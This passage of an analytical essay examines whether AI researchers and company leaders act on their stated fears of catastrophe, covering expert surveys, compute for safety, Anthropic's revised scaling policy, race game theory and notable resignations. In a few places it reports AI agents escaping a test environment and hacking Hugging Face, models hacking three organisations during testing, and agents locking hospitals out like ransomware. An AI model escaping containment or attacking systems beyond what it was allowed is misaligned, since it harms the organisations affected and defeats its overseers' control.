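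Although 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, 43% thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks were overstated. Those two views are consistent, but people who hold both are unlikely to recommend drastic action.

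People's recommendations tended to fit their beliefs about the risk. Field asked when we should build AI that surpasses the best scientists, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", and the answers correlated strongly with views on how serious the risk was. Field also asked people how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who wanted the more capable AI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. So the disagreement over speed may come largely from different beliefs about the danger, and much less from people ignoring a danger they believe in.

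### Does learning raise concern?

Respondents who were less familiar with safety research were also less worried. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Another possible explanation is that people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety.

The link between knowing about instrumental convergence and taking AI risk seriously is weaker than Field's discussion suggests. The correlation between knowing about it and thinking that the risks are overstated was −.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Part of the correlation may come from fewer than a dozen safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They know the terms because of their job, and they probably chose the job because they were worried.

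In Grace and colleagues' much larger sample, the link is probably a gap of seven points. About 41% of those who had thought a lot about superhuman AI seem to have put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. One table reports 71% for the first group, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Another table in the same paper gives that group a median of 5% for the same outcome, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The first table probably swaps two figures for this group, and 41% would fit the 38% for the whole sample. On extinction or disempowerment, the medians were 9% for people who had thought a lot and 5% for people who had thought little.

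Field tested the first explanation directly by giving each person a randomly chosen short text to read. Three of the texts, including one by Russell, warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. But each took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past this stage, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

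Soares's hour-long talk at Harvard had more effect, raising estimates by an average of 12 points among people who had known a little about the subject. However, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between people's familiarity with the subject and their estimates before the talk. If learning raised concern permanently, people who arrived knowing a great deal should have started with higher estimates than newcomers. The lack of correlation is only weak evidence against a lasting effect, since well-informed people who weren't worried had little reason to come.

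Hearing the arguments about AI risk probably raises some newcomers' estimates, and some people who are already worried probably seek the arguments out. A survey that followed the same researchers for several years could show whether they usually worry first or hear the arguments first. Teaching every researcher the vocabulary of AI safety would probably leave most of the disagreement unresolved, because even among those who had thought a lot about the subject, more than half seem to have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or less.

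### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The most detailed recent evidence on priorities comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds between September and November 2025, and could revise their answers after reading what the others thought. The study covered 24 kinds of risk over the following five years.

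For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The average severity therefore weights each level by its estimated likelihood. Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments carry on as they are, plus AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control.

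| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe in five years | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Outside the top five |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | Outside the top five |

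Misalignment missed the top five on both lists. False information made the first list, although experts thought it less likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe. The scale makes this possible. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm, such as 50 casualties, scores 3. A risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of killing more than a million people also scores 3, although its expected death toll is at least 10,000 times as high.

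The severity scale also has no separate level for extinction. Anything that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic, so the death of 8 billion people gets the same rating as a cyberattack that costs just over $100 billion. Respondents who think extinction is uniquely bad could not express that in the severity ratings. They could express it when choosing their three main concerns, but that question covered only five years, so someone who expects humans to lose control of AI in 2035 could have left out misalignment.

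Loss of control may also have ranked lower because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues defined dangerous capabilities to include harm from misaligned systems as well as from misuse, and that category ranked near the top of both lists. The low ranking of misalignment is therefore weak evidence that these experts were unconcerned about losing control.

Unlike most surveys, this one also asked how much action would reduce the risks. The experts thought that if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment would fall by eight points to 9%, and the chance of one from dangerous capabilities by ten points to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left these efforts vague, so different experts may have pictured different policies. Still, people who expect ordinary measures to nearly halve a large risk have a strong reason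 to recommend them. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

These experts are less representative than Grace and colleagues' sample. Some nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones they fear most. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those were for much larger catastrophes.

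### Stated risk and daily work

Even a representative survey of risk estimates would not show whether researchers act on them. The closest evidence is how much attention respondents to the 2023 survey had paid to the subject. Of these respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but 10% said the social impacts of superhuman AI had been a particular interest of theirs. So at least 27% of respondents saw a risk of that size in their own field without having taken a particular interest in it.

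That gap between belief and attention is real, but we can't infer much from it about what researchers work on. A researcher may read often about superhuman AI but design advertising software, or work on making AI systems easier to interpret without having thought much about superhuman AI. Field recorded whether people worked in academia, industry or safety. The safety researchers were much less likely to call the risks overstated, but there were few of them and worry was probably a reason they chose the job, so this can't show how often worried researchers move into safety.

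To properly measure the gap between researchers' risk estimates and their choice of work, a survey would have to ask each person how high they think the risk is, what they work on, and how much they think the risk would fall if they switched to safety. The last answer matters most. An image recognition specialist who puts the risk at 20% may reasonably stay in their field if they think they would be a mediocre safety researcher, but their estimate is much harder to reconcile with their job if they think they would be good at safety research and the field is short of people.

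## What AI companies and their leaders have done

The heads of frontier AI companies decide what hundreds of people work on and how to use billions of dollars' worth of computing power, while a worried researcher can usually change little except their own job. The company heads' conduct is therefore better evidence of how much weight they give to the risk.

Two of the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement issued new warnings in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet, and wrote that companies must slow down how quickly they make their models more capable. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei thought every developer should act as if this had happened to them. According to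 ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Altman agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Both men added that they didn't mean stopping. Altman's standard is also so vague that a company could meet it by delaying a model for a day. The companies' records on computing power, promises and political influence are easier to judge.

### Compute and staff

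In July 2023, five weeks after Altman signed the statement, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, both leaders of the team in charge of this work had resigned and the company had disbanded the team. Fortune then reported, in May 2024, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%. Altman replied to one of the former leaders that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it.

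Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised computing power would soon have been a small share of its total, because the 20% referred to what the company had in July 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled each year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three.

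Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems used about 12%, although the two categories may overlap. Amodei wrote in September that using AI to build better AI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Yet the share of the company's AI research and development led by its model Claude had risen from less than 1% in February to about 26% in August, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

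Anthropic says the 6% understates its safety effort because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. This is reasonable, since someone who spends the day reading a model's transcripts uses little compute. But Anthropic also decided what counted as safety work, and the figure covers only one week, so it can't show a trend. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that Anthropic would expect its figures to shift if the industry coordinated on slowing down.

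A small share can still be a lot of money. By You's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the $10 billion went to research and development, 6% of that half would be $300 million. Spending that much every quarter would come to nearly three times the entire 2023 bill in a year. Whether this is enough depends on whether safety gets harder as models become more capable, in which case the share is a better guide than the amount.

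Moving staff is a clearer sign of priorities, because it takes people away from making models more capable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing the size of the teams they came from.

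In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capabilities research. In the main version of the model, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves 880 million lives in expectation. The result depends on assumptions about how well safety research works, and nobody has been able to measure that.

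In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't delay a company's progress on capabilities, so a company that feels unable to slow down because of its rivals could still do much more safety research by serving fewer customers. It would lose revenue, which in reality might leave it with less compute later. Even so, competition is a much better excuse for not stopping than for a small safety budget.

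### Promises to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company would need stronger safeguards before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

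Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* always allowed exceptions to its commitments, and those exceptions broadened over time. The table draws on the changelog in the policy (2026) and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause if safeguards fell behind, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
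| 2.0, October 2024 | The same, but it might lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay only if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safety measures that it didn't yet match |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that it might consider pausing in other cases |

Anthropic also relaxed other parts of the policy. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard. It said that very few employees could steal a model, so the change hardly affected the risk. In July 2026 it clarified when AI would count as having dramatically accelerated AI research, one of the conditions for its strictest requirements. If AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress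 constant, the condition would not be met.

Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy in February because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

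Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered this a broken commitment. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to think it was better to admit the constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had already thought an actual pause unlikely. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a very expensive pause.

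A conditional promise requires little sacrifice until its condition is nearly met, so Anthropic's 2023 promise was weak evidence of how much it would give up for safety. Dropping the promise as the higher thresholds approached is stronger evidence that the company ranked staying at the frontier above keeping the risk from its own models below a fixed level. Anthropic more or less accepts this description. It argues that if careful companies stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

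OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar escape clauses. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of a model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. If every company's commitments depend on what its rivals do, one careless company can give all the others grounds to abandon theirs.

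On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had caused the decision and that he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current (Anthropic, 2026), so no new rule appears to have required the delay.

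Reports differ on what the company delayed. Nolan writes that it pushed back training, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describe a delay to the release. The difference matters because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. The delay is also a weak costly signal, because Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors didn't expect it to cost the company much.

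### What outsiders could check

The best-known outside assessment of the companies is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts uses public documents and the companies' answers to a survey to grade each company in several areas. One is existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In both 2025 editions, published in July and December, no company scored above a D in existential safety, although Anthropic's overall grade was a C+.

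The Institute campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, and it chose both the panel and the indicators. Companies that publish more can also score better without being any safer, and the 2025 grades predate the new policy, the hacking incidents and the delay. But the low grades for existential safety are hard to blame entirely on bias, because Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

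Access to a company's internal evidence should allow better assessments. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

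Anthropic's reason for secrecy was that the information could help other developers move faster. Someone worried about a race would want that secrecy, but so would a company protecting its profits. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement without being able to check much of it, though this is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

### The race argument as a game

The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition by employees of AI companies. The signatories argued that competitive pressure prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but if both do, they end up worse off than if they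 had cooperated.

Suppose two companies can each halt or continue. The risk of extinction is 2% if both halt, 18% if only one continues and 20% if both continue. Each company's score is the percentage chance that humanity survives, plus 20 points if the company continues alone and wins the market, or minus 20 if it halts alone and loses the market.

| | Company B halts | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
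| **Company A halts** | A: 98, B: 98 | A: 62, B: 102 |
| **Company A continues** | A: 102, B: 62 | A: 80, B: 80 |

If B halts, A gets 102 by continuing and 98 by halting. If B continues, A gets 80 by continuing and 62 by halting. So A should continue whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 80, although they would each have got 98 if both had halted.

The numbers are invented, but the argument does assume that A places a high value on winning the market relative to avoiding extinction. If B halts, A raises the risk of extinction by 16 percentage points by continuing. A continues only because it values winning at 20 points, so it would accept a 20-point higher chance of everyone dying in order to win. An executive who thinks extinction is far worse than losing the market should value winning at much less.

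If winning and losing are worth only 5 points, A gets 87 by continuing alone and 98 from a joint halt, so it no longer wants to break an agreement. It should still continue if B does, since continuing gets it 80 and halting gets it 77. Each company now wants to halt if it can be sure the other will too, which is a much easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma. If winning is worth less than 2 points, A should halt even if B continues, because halting lowers the risk from 20% to 18%.

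The best version of the race argument therefore doesn't rely on profit. If B is so careless that the risk would rise to 25% with B as the only developer left, A should continue even if it cares only about survival. This is close to Anthropic's reasoning, but it requires Anthropic to judge that its own presence makes everyone safer.

Companies can also tolerate short pauses. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and Anthropic accepted a six-week delay. A country should be able to tolerate a delay of several weeks too, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. Competition is therefore a poor reason to reject every delay, though it is a reason to reject a long unilateral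 halt.

### Did the companies ask for common rules?

If companies keep building only because their rivals would otherwise overtake them, they should want rules that bind everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a law against continuing would raise each company's score from 80 to 98. Whether a company supports such laws is therefore a good test of the race argument.

The companies gave little support to an early bill on catastrophic AI risk. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and, after legislators made changes, Amodei told the governor that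 the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it that September.

A Californian law couldn't have stopped a Chinese company, but it would have bound the main American rivals, and the companies also cite competition with those rivals as a reason for not slowing down. OpenAI's preference for federal rules would be more convincing if it had campaigned as hard for strict ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the form of the dangers was unclear in 2023 and 2024, so detailed laws could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require companies to disclose their safety procedures but don't limit how fast they develop AI.

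In June 2026, Amodei asked for much more, proposing that independent experts test the most powerful AI models for four dangers, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block a model that failed. He compared the models to aircraft. Williams and Freund had earlier criticised Anthropic for doing less to promote regulation than its own argument required. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed limits on how quickly companies can use AI to build more capable AI.

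These proposals fit the race argument well. Amodei suggested a law under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own. A company that feared being overtaken would accept a short delay alone and ask for a longer one that applied to everyone.

Some people who want regulation were less impressed by Anthropic's draft of an actual bill. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked version was stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, in some ways and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. A federal law that replaces state rules can still fit the race argument, since it would bind companies nationwide, but only if it is at least as strict as the rules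 it replaces.

OpenAI has recently relied more on talks and proposals for voluntary measures. Altman told reporters in July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down and that OpenAI had helped shape the employees' petition. In September he wanted companies to start coordinating without waiting for legislation. Two months later Pachocki proposed that companies adopt shared limits and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models.

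His proposed limits would depend partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing its loss figures, which companies rarely share, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't capture the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. But exchanging figures lets companies check on each other, which they need to do if each would halt only once it was sure the others would too.

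A rule that slows everyone down also protects whoever is ahead, so leaders' support for common rules doesn't prove that they fear extinction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. He objects to letting the industry police itself. This self-interest explains less about Altman and Musk, who also welcomed the proposed slowdown even though, in Karpf's view, Anthropic was beating OpenAI.

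AI companies and their leaders have funded groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, opposes strict state regulation of AI. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation cost far more than signing a statement, but it was small for a company that would spend nearly $10 billion on compute in a single quarter.

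The race argument fits Anthropic's conduct since June 2026 much better than its earlier conduct. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. Companies that expected to be trapped in a dangerous race had good reason to seek binding rules early, because passing a law and building the means to enforce it take years.

### Is a careful leader better than a careless one?

Someone can accept that the race is dangerous and still think a careful company should try to win it. Amodei calls his version of this idea the "Race to the Top". In his view, a successful company can show that good safety practices are compatible with commercial success, and rivals will copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to tell that to the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually become much more interested in the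 practice.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have done so. Some also adopted filters against questions about biological weapons. Such frameworks later helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

But influence can also increase the risk. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, some of them arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Nobody can observe how fast and how carefully Anthropic's rivals would have moved without it, so we can't know whether the company has reduced the risk overall.

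It is also hard to tell which company is careful. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Leaders are bound to judge their own company's care generously, and if the leaders of several companies each believe theirs is the safest, they will all race to stay ahead.

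Some leaders have offered a weaker defence. If Anyone Builds It quotes Musk as saying that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. That is a reason to think taking part might not make things worse, but a new company still adds to the competition that makes it hard for anyone to stop.

The careful-leader defence can be tested, because it predicts that the leader will use its lead to slow down when the danger grows. The November delay is modest evidence that Anthropic will. For its most capable models, Anthropic's policy also commits it to delay as needed if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or if every competitor that has or will soon have one has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. If Anthropic were only slightly ahead of even one careless rival, neither condition would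 be met, so the policy would not oblige it to slow down.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. He has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, and pointed out that this leaves a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine.

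Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the standard bridge engineers aim for, a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over 50 years. Amodei's range is 10,000 to 25,000 times that limit. The comparison leaves out AI's potential benefits, such as curing disease, so Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery fits better. Even so, an engineer would not normally open a bridge today if another year of work would make it much safer.

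Amodei believes that AI is in a similar position. He wrote in September that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. If two years cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 15%, the lower risk would save 5% of the people now alive in expectation. About 1.5% would die because of the delay, even if AI would otherwise have prevented nearly all deaths in that time. So on his view of what extra time can achieve, the benefits of AI are a reason to build it eventually, but not as fast as possible.

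He accepts this conclusion now but rejected it in 2023, because he thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. His position resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause when there is a real system to test. It makes his earlier haste consistent with his fear, but it raises the standard for what Anthropic does next. If now is the useful time to slow down, six weeks is a small part of the year or two he thinks would help.

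## What individual researchers and campaigners have done

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him but stayed at the company. They had much the same fear, so fear alone can't explain why only Coxon left.

### Who left and who stayed

Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation post. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they must build superintelligence first because nobody else would do it responsibly. According to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he left because he had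 concluded that progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. Queally (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he found its safety efforts earnest but decided no company could do this work responsibly. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His resignation is therefore evidence of where he expects the race to lead rather than of any particular wrongdoing.

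Hubinger also said that Anthropic, his employer, was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic and also stayed, wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down" (The Washington Times, 2026).

Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more. He called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said this in one of the videos that Palisade Research, a non-profit, had collected from current and former employees of AI companies.

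| Researcher | Estimate | What the researcher did |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% for extinction within a decade | Stayed at Anthropic |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% for extinction, no date given | Stayed at Google DeepMind |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% for extinction from smarter-than-human AI | Had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, then co-founded a non-profit |
| Paul Christiano (in 2023) | 10–20% for an AI takeover that kills many or most people | Left OpenAI in 2021 and rejoined in 2026 |

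The estimates refer to different events, and four people are too few to show a pattern. But the table shows that someone can work at a frontier AI company while putting the risk at 10%, and that the same person can leave such a company and later go back.

David Robinson left OpenAI in early autumn after three and a half years at the company, where he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, presents him as the latest in a line of employees to quit over AI safety. In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted them to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI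 Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

One of Robinson's examples was AI agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock hospitals out of their computer systems. Someone could believe his whole account without expecting extinction, so his departure is better evidence about how OpenAI works than about how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

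Others left for mixed or unknown reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, feared a "whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI (Global News, *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*). Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left as the company merged its safety and research teams (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*), and managers often leave because of reorganisations. Christiano said he left OpenAI in 2021 because he wanted to do more theoretical work and OpenAI wasn't the best place for it (Fortune, 2023).

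### What a resignation can prove

A public resignation is a costly signal, and its value as evidence depends on how much more often believers resign than non-believers.

Suppose half of a group of 2,000 researchers sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone. In one year, 5% of the believers resign with a public warning, and 1% of the others do the same for another reason, such as wanting attention. Then 50 believers and 10 non-believers resign, and 950 of the 1,940 who stay are believers. An observer who began with a 50% estimate that a given researcher was a believer would raise it to 83% if the researcher resigned, but would only lower it to 49% if the researcher stayed.

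The numbers are invented, but staying in a job is weak evidence of disbelief whenever most believers stay. An observer who knew only that Hubinger kept his job could infer almost nothing about whether he meant what he said.

Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by resigning. He had worked there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Someone who cared mostly about money would have waited two more months. But Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, and he hasn't disclosed how much he gave up.

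Coxon could hardly have expected his post to get more than 100 million views, though he might have wanted fame, and he told TIME that he hoped to work on explaining to people what the world will look like. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg also describes "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Coxon's larger audience is not evidence that he was more sincere than Sharma or more likely to be right.

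Hubinger seems to have sacrificed less by making his statement, because he kept his salary. Saying publicly, just before a share sale, that your employer has no plan for controlling its product could be risky. However, Anthropic itself intended to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so its employees probably risked less by speaking candidly than they would have elsewhere.

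Hubinger's earlier work is better evidence. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) says that Hubinger means his estimate and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models were profitable. Benton used to report to Hubinger but had already left Anthropic, so he had less reason to flatter Hubinger. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, makes a similar argument about the whole field. Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the danger by 2008, which a plan to raise share prices in 2026 can't explain.

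This defence works for people who joined early, but less well for those who joined once salaries were high. Coxon thought that many more people at OpenAI than at Anthropic were there just for the money or hadn't really thought about the stakes.

### Kokotajlo's equity

The clearest case is that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, though the New York Times put his equity at about $1.7 million and he said it made up roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

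In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the agreements. Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI stated that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. It also released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, so Kokotajlo did not have to give up the money.

That outcome doesn't weaken his refusal as evidence, because its strength depends on what he expected when he refused. If he thought he had an even chance of losing everything, the expected cost was $850,000.

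Kokotajlo had already decided to leave, so all he could gain by refusing to sign was the freedom to speak. That makes his refusal easier to interpret than a resignation, which also changes a person's pay, colleagues and daily work. He might have refused on principle, out of anger at being pressured, or because he wanted a public career as a critic. But most people with those motives would still find 85% of their family's wealth a high price, and a belief that the public urgently needed to hear about the danger explains the refusal well.

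The choice also makes sense under the rule that compares the change in risk with the cost. If a good charity can save a life for about $5,000, then $1.7 million could save 340 people. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, Kokotajlo's freedom to speak was worth more than those 340 lives if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 24 million. He went on to found the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, and Coxon told TIME that the project had inspired him. Nobody knows whether this reduced the risk, but a reduction that small is at least plausible.

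Lawfare argued that if Kokotajlo, Leike and their colleague Cullen O'Keefe were honest about the danger, they gave up perhaps their best chance to reduce it by leaving OpenAI, and would have done so only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. This is a good reason to take the departures seriously, but there are other possible explanations. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he may have found a better place to do the same work.

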